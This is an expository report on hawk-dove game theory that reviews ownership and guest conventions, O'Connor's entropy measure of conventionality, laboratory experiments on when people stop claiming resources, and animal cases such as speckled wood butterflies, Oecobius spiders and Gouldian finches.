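Popular hosts can rise in rank only if they earn something each time they give way. To test this, Foley and colleagues subtracted a constant from each payoff when calculating ranks, but left the payoffs used for learning unchanged. Subtracting 0.4 turns payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 into 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4. A host who gives way to five visitors then gains no more than a host with none, so popularity no longer raises anyone's rank. With constants of this size or larger, the cycles vanished and ranks changed erratically. The guest convention still emerged, although some top-ranked hosts kept switching between hawk and dove.

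The rank cycles occur only when giving way is profitable in itself. In the classic game, a dove gets 0 from a hawk, so the cycles are not a general property of hawk-dove contests. Giving way may be profitable when a visit brings trade or company, but an animal driven from a food patch gains nothing from being chosen often as a partner.

The guest convention's survival in this test offers only limited reassurance, because the payoffs individuals learned from were never negative. The Roth-Erev rule cannot handle negative payoffs without modification. Hosts in the model cannot refuse visits, but with these payoffs they would not want to, since 0.4 is better than the zero they would get alone. If each visit left a yielding host worse off, real hosts would have a reason to refuse, and visitors would then lose the dove hosts on whom the convention depends.

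In these models, a host who gives way also either keeps its territory or can find another without severe loss, as Foley and colleagues pointed out in 2018. In 2021 they added that bullies must not be able to put general obstacles in other people's way. A bully who controls the only well, or who can stop others from leaving, would be much harder to isolate.

### Is a rule without a rival a convention?

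For Lewis, a rule is a convention only if another rule could have solved the same problem. Foley and colleagues doubt that the guest rule qualifies, because partner choice and unequal strength together leave it no stable rival. Their doubt applies only when f ≥ dh. When f < dh, a visitor who fights an owner gets less than it would by giving way, even if it wins, so the ownership rule is self-enforcing once established, although partner choice makes it unlikely to arise.

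One reply is that being a convention is a matter of degree. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, measures how arbitrary a solution is by how uncertain its emergence was. If outcome i arises with probability Pi, the measure is the entropy

−Σ Pi log2 Pi.

O'Connor's measure gives 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one outcome is guaranteed. Only a trait that scores 0 is not conventional at all. The hawk-dove conventions score 1 bit with random meetings and f below 0.4. The guest rule scores 0 with partner choice and f above 0.4, which confirms the doubt about whether it is conventional in the case that prompted that doubt. With weaker power asymmetry, the guest rule scores between 0 and 1 bit.

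O'Connor acknowledges that the result depends on how one represents the situation. The result is 0 bits if the question is which rule will emerge among people who already choose their partners. It is higher if it is also uncertain whether they will be able to choose partners, because ownership could then have emerged instead.

Ownership poses the opposite puzzle, because partner choice should make it rare if it is a convention, yet it seems to be widespread. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) likewise found that possession led people to coordinate only on ownership in a laboratory hawk-dove game. Smead and Forber, who also worked on the network models, argue in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2020) that the value of the resource may be crucial. Ownership is conventional but seldom evolves when the resource is worth little, and it predominates at high values only because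 holding the resource matters so much that ownership is no longer merely a convention.

High value alone is not enough to sustain an ownership norm. In the classic game with C = 10, suppose the resource is worth 12 to the owner and 4 to the intruder. The owner does better to fight whatever the intruder does, and the intruder then does better to give way, so ownership is the only equilibrium. If the resource is worth 12 to both, both fight and there is no ownership norm. The argument therefore requires a difference between the two parties, such as a higher value to the owner or a better chance of winning. Grafen's desperados are the extreme case of intruders with just as much at stake.

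A rule can also remain conventional when one side has a reason to prefer it. O'Connor simulated a game in which two people must take different tasks, and made one division of the tasks increasingly profitable. The measure of conventionality was 1 bit with no extra benefit, 0.47 with a benefit of 4, and 0.24 with a benefit of 9, which corresponds to the better division emerging about 96% of the time. Value can likewise make ownership more predictable well before it rules out the alternative.

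UC Irvine's *Ownership and Convention* (2022), a talk abstract, reports experimental evidence that property norms are conventional rather than natural, although not every convention can count as a genuine property norm. This evidence may also be relevant because it concerns how people think about ownership, but it doesn't settle whether ownership first spread by chance or because holding resources was valuable.

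Smead and Forber allow that conventional ownership norms can originate in nonconventional ways. If the resource in the example above later became less important to owners, so that it was worth 4 to both parties, the guest convention would also be an equilibrium and would serve the population equally well. But anyone who switched to it alone would do worse, so a population that adopted ownership when there was no alternative would keep it after one appeared.

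## What experiments with people and studies of animals show

None of the studies described here directly tested the hawk threshold, which would require gradually adding individuals who always fight to a population that follows a convention, and recording when the others stop claiming. Several experiments with people are still relevant, because their results show roughly how often subjects in the aggressive role met a hawk and how often they kept claiming. The experiment closest to a direct test varied how often people met members of their own group. The animal studies are mostly about which animals win contests, and biologists still disagree about why those animals win.

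### A convention from coloured cards

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, tested whether an arbitrary label is enough to start a convention. They recruited 640 people, mostly students in Sydney, for 32 sessions. A hawk that met a dove got 2 Australian dollars and the dove got nothing. Two doves got 1 each, and two hawks lost 2 each, so p* was one third. In 24 of the sessions, every subject drew a card from a shuffled pack, half red and half blue. Opponents changed each round. Subjects saw their opponent's colour before they chose, and afterwards they saw how often each colour had played hawk.

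Subjects played 32 rounds of hawk-dove and 32 rounds of a version with a third, co-operative action. Hawk-dove came first in 16 of the sessions in which subjects were labelled red or blue. In 15 of these, one colour came to play hawk much more than the other when the two met, and the pattern settled after about 16 rounds on average. Blue players became the more aggressive group in nine sessions and red players in six.

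People followed these conventions loosely. Over all 32 rounds, including those before the pattern had settled, players of the favoured colour played hawk in 62% of their meetings with the other colour, and players of the disfavoured colour did so in 26%. Both halves of the convention were still worth following. By the formulas given earlier, a favoured player gained 0.23 per meeting by fighting rather than giving way, and a disfavoured player gained 0.86 by giving way rather than fighting.

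Without colours, subjects should have settled into playing hawk a third of the time, but they played it about half the time. At that rate, dove earns about 0.5 per contest and hawk roughly nothing, yet over 32 rounds too few people switched to dove to close the gap. People can evidently stay on the wrong side of a threshold for some time, even when the loss is large and the computer shows them what everyone else is doing.

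Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis also asked subjects to predict each opponent's action, and rewarded correct predictions with a better chance in a lottery, so we can check whether people stopped claiming when they expected resistance. In the last 11 rounds of the three-action game, favoured players who expected a disfavoured opponent to play hawk played hawk only 16% of the time. When they expected hawk from another favoured player, they played it 73% of the time, although fighting a hawk cost them 2 and giving way cost nothing. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the convention had given favoured players a sense of entitlement, and that they answered expected hostility with hostility. For people who respond this way, the threshold calculated from money alone is too low.

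(The percentages are approximate at best, because the published counts do not agree. The table lists 1,762 occasions on which disfavoured players predicted hawk from a favoured opponent, but elsewhere it implies only 760 predictions of any kind in those meetings.)

The third action, co-operation, changed how disfavoured players treated each other. Two co-operators got 3 each, but a hawk got 4 from a co-operator, who lost 1. In sessions with an established convention, about 90% of late meetings between two disfavoured players ended in mutual co-operation, compared with 4% of those between two favoured players. When people played the three-action game first, a colour convention formed during it in only one of eight sessions. People who easily form a convention around a label when they have two actions may therefore fail to do so when they have a better way of sharing.

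### When people stop following advice

An experimenter's recommendations can replace the slow growth of a convention. Duffy and Feltovich point out that Cason and Sharma's subjects followed about 80% of recommendations even against human opponents, whom they trusted less than robots programmed to follow them.

Duffy and Feltovich's own data are better for examining the threshold, which was 0.4 in their game. The next table shows how often someone told to play hawk would have met another hawk, calculated from how often opponents disobeyed. It covers the last five rounds with recommendations, when subjects had the most experience.

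| Recommendations | Chance of meeting a hawk when told "hawk" | Gain from obeying | Obeyed "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 21% | 0.96 | 61% |
| Good | 23% | 0.85 | 75% |
| Very good | 46% | −0.32 | 23% |
| Bad | 49% | −0.45 | 53% |

Results in the "very good" treatment matched the theory's prediction. Over all 20 rounds, the chance of meeting a hawk was 39%, just below the threshold, and subjects told to play hawk obeyed about half the time. By the last five rounds, the chance had passed the threshold and obedience had collapsed to 23%. The evidence for this collapse is thin, though, because these recommendations seldom told anyone to play hawk, and the 23% represents only five choices out of 22.

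In the "bad" treatment, obedience to "hawk" rose slightly towards the end, even though obeying had become a losing choice. Participants therefore retreated in only one of the two treatments where claiming had stopped being worthwhile.

Slow learning may be part of the reason. Duffy and Feltovich found that subjects were more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had worked before, but past success explained very little of their behaviour. Subjects stuck with their policy of obeying or disobeying 65% of the time after a choice that turned out to be the best response, and 61% of the time after a mistake.

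Bone and colleagues happened to run a treatment almost exactly at the threshold. Their payoffs were 17, 14, 11 and 2, so the threshold p* was one quarter. Each treatment had 48 subjects, who played 20 rounds in groups of eight. The public method always advised one player to play hawk and the other dove. The private method did so two thirds of the time and otherwise advised both to play dove. Under either method, anyone told to play hawk knew that the opponent had been told to play dove, so the only risk was that the opponent would disobey.

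| Advice | Rounds | Chance of meeting a hawk when told "hawk" | Obeyed "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1–10 | 14% | 65% |
| Public | 11–20 | 10% | 73% |
| Private | 1–10 | 24% | 71% |
| Private | 11–20 | 25% | 60% |

The third column is again this report's own calculation. Under the public method, opponents became more obedient and claims became more common. Under the private method, the chance of meeting a hawk rose from just below the threshold to just above it, and claims became less common. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but Bone and colleagues did not test them over time, and with six groups per treatment they could be partly chance.

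Differences between the groups of eight support the same conclusion. In the two public groups where claimants met the fewest hawks, 4% and 5% of the time, subjects followed the instruction to play hawk in 80% and 88% of cases. In the other four groups, claimants met hawks 11% to 19% of the time and followed the instruction in 51% to 74% of cases. All six groups were below the threshold, so claiming was always the best response, but people claimed less often where it had a lower payoff. This is closer to the gradual decline of the logit rule than to a sudden switch at p*. More frequent claiming could also be the reason claimants met fewer hawks, because people who see most opponents claim have a stronger reason to obey when told to give way.

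Overall, subjects in the public treatment obeyed "dove" 88% of the time and "hawk" only 69% of the time. Bone and colleagues think dove looked safer, and that some subjects may have been trying for the equal outcome in which both play dove. Either motive would make people give up claims well before there were enough hawks to justify it.

### The nearest test of the threshold

Experimenters can also create roles by dividing people into two groups. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) let subjects change their action at any moment during 120-second periods. When everyone belonged to one population, the share of hawks settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When members of one group met only members of the other, behaviour moved clearly towards a convention in which one group played hawk and the other dove.

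According to the study's *Online Appendices*, subjects in the single population switched actions less and less often in later periods, until most specialised in one action, more commonly hawk, instead of randomising. Committed hawks can therefore appear among ordinary people with identical payoffs, at least where there are no roles to follow.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, tested cases between these two. Each of their six sessions had two groups of 12 people. Each subject played one action at a time against both groups. Payoffs from the other group had weight κ, and those from the subject's own group had weight 1 − κ. The experimenters used six values of κ from 0 to 1, for 210 seconds each, in a different order in each session. A hawk got 15 from a dove and 0 from another hawk, while a dove got 9 from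 another dove and 3 from a hawk, so p* was two thirds.

The hawk threshold explains when a convention between the groups should hold. Suppose one group plays only hawk and the other only dove. A member of the hawk group meets hawks only inside that group, with an effective chance of 1 − κ, so hawk remains the better action as long as

1 − κ < p*.

A member of the dove group meets hawks only in the other group, with an effective chance of κ, so dove remains the better action as long as

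κ > p*.

When p* is two thirds, the hawks' condition holds whenever κ is above one third, but the doves' condition fails when κ is below two thirds. Doves then meet so many other doves that they would do better by fighting.

As κ falls further toward ½, the share of hawks in the dove group should rise toward one third, while the other group still plays only hawk. Below ½, the difference between the groups should disappear, because most of each member's payoff then comes from its own group. If one group becomes more hawkish, its members face more hawks than before and have a reason to switch back to dove.

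Benndorf and colleagues measured separation as the difference between the two groups' shares of hawks in the last 60 seconds.

| Weight of the other group, κ | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 in every session |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | around 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the sixth |
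| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Separation increased significantly from κ = 0.4 to 0.6 and again from 0.6 to 0.8. So mixing replaced role-based play in about the predicted region, but less sharply than predicted, and the point of change varied between sessions.

The experiment tests the yielding half of the convention. When members of the hawk group meet each other, they in effect face unconditional hawks, while members of the dove group in effect face unconditional doves. With these payoffs, the dove group was the first to lose its incentive to follow the convention. In a game with p* at one third, the hawk group should instead be the first to stop following it, as κ fell below two thirds. That game would be a closer parallel to a population with too many unconditional hawks.

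Even then, the design would measure whether a convention forms, not whether an established one survives, because Benndorf and colleagues assigned people to new groups and gave them random starting actions before each change in κ. Some of the theory discussed earlier implies that an established convention could survive under conditions where a new one would not form, and this experiment cannot detect that difference.

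At high κ, most departures from the convention came from the dove group. With κ at 1, the hawk group played hawk more than 99% of the time in five sessions and 96% in the sixth, while in several sessions the dove group still played hawk almost 20% of the time. Benndorf and colleagues interpret this as resistance by some members of the dove group, who could see that they were heading for the lower payoff and kept playing hawk in the hope of reversing the convention. At κ = 0.8, the groups sometimes swapped roles more than once in a session. The resistance never came near to making hawk unprofitable for the hawk group, which would have had to meet hawks in more than two thirds of its encounters.

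At low κ, both groups played hawk somewhat less often than the predicted two thirds of the time. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, show that random errors in choice can account for this shortage of hawks and the incomplete separation, because errors move behaviour towards an even split between hawk and dove. This would also explain why Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis found more hawks than the predicted one third, and why Duffy and Feltovich's subjects, without recommendations, played hawk 41% of the time when the prediction was 40%.

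A larger experiment by Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) used 48 variants of such coupled games. The results again largely matched the theory, with some systematic deviations.

### Butterflies that respect owners, and spiders that do not

The standard animal example of the ownership convention is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males wait for females in sunlit patches. Nicholas Davies (1978), in *Territorial Defence in the Speckled Wood Butterfly*, found that the owner of a patch always won. The owner and the intruder spiralled upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder left.

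To test whether owners won because they were better fighters, Davies removed some of them and let other males settle in their patches. When he released the original owners, the new owners won, even if they had held the patch for only a few seconds. He also arranged for two males to occupy the same patch without noticing each other. When they met, each behaved as the owner, and the contest lasted about ten times as long as usual. One would expect this of two followers who both believe they hold the aggressive role.

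Later researchers questioned whether ownership itself settles these contests. Stutt and Willmer (1998) proposed that owners win because basking in the sun has made them warmer than intruders from the shade. Kemp and Wiklund (2004) argued that the more aggressive males tend to accumulate as owners, so owners would usually win even if butterflies ignored who had arrived first. Davies's reversals are hard to reconcile with a fixed difference in aggression, but they fit a difference in temperature somewhat better, since a replacement warms up in the sun while the captive does not. Neither explanation easily accounts for the replacements that won after a few seconds.

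The dispute affects whether the calculated threshold of 40% applies. In the classic game with V = 4 and C = 10, an owner with a better than 71% chance of beating the intruders who fight does best to fight back however many of them there are. If owners are that much stronger or warmer, no share of unconditional hawks would make them give up their claims. Even on Davies's reading, the butterflies show only that a convention can hold when nearly everyone follows it. He did not observe a population where a substantial minority of intruders refused to leave. The stakes are also low for the butterflies, so Grafen did not count the species against his desperado argument.

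Biologists' usual example of the guest convention is *Oecobius civitas*, a Mexican spider that J. Wesley Burgess described in *Social Spiders* (*Scientific American*, 1976). These spiders live in crowded groups under rocks, each with its own web and hiding place. A spider driven out of its hiding place may run into a neighbour's. The neighbour darts out without attacking and looks for another refuge, where it may displace a third spider. A single disturbance can therefore send much of the group into new homes within seconds.

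Burgess's account describes the spiders' behaviour but does not test a convention. Leaving is a best response for the occupant if the newcomer would otherwise fight, and the account does not establish what happens to an occupant that stays. The occupant may simply be fleeing a sudden intruder, and it loses little by leaving if other refuges are close by. The spiders are therefore a plausible example of the guest convention where homes are easy to replace, but the account provides no evidence about how many stubborn owners such a convention could withstand.

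### An inherited hawk

Unconditional hawks exist in at least one wild species. Gouldian finches, small seed-eating birds of northern Australia, have red or black heads, or very rarely yellow ones. Red-headed birds are more aggressive. *Watch out! High vigilance at small waterholes when alone in open trees* puts red-headed birds at about 30% of the population and black-headed birds at about 70%. Head colour is inherited through a single location on the Z chromosome, as *Genetics and evidence for balancing selection of a sex-linked colour polymorphism* explains, and the red variant is dominant.

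In *The hawk-dove game in a sexually reproducing species* (2014), Kokko, Griffith and Pryke presented the finches as the first documented case of hawks and doves with separately inherited strategies. Red-headed birds dominate black-headed ones and can spread when they are rare. When they are common they do badly, mainly because constant conflict with other red-headed birds makes them poorer parents. Loss of offspring therefore limits the hawks more than injury in fights does.

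The classic game is too simple for the finches because it ignores sex differences in inheritance. In that game, a stable share of 30% means that C is a little over three times V. But male birds have two Z chromosomes and females have one, so a dominant variant for red on the Z shows up more often in males. With random mating and equal numbers of each sex, an overall share of 30% would mean about 38% of males and 22% of females. The two sexes could not both settle at the same hawk threshold, even if they had identical payoffs. Kokko, Griffith and Pryke therefore extended the original game, which assumes that offspring copy one parent, to cover sexual reproduction.

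The finch study supports the claim that aggression becomes less beneficial as aggressors become more common, and the threshold calculation depends on that claim. Unlike the hidden hawks of the basic model, red-headed finches can be recognised before a contest starts, so a black-headed bird can give way without fighting first. The study also concerns competition between the two types, not a rule about owners and intruders, so it doesn't show whether black-headed birds would respect ownership among themselves or how many red-headed neighbours it would take to stop them doing so.
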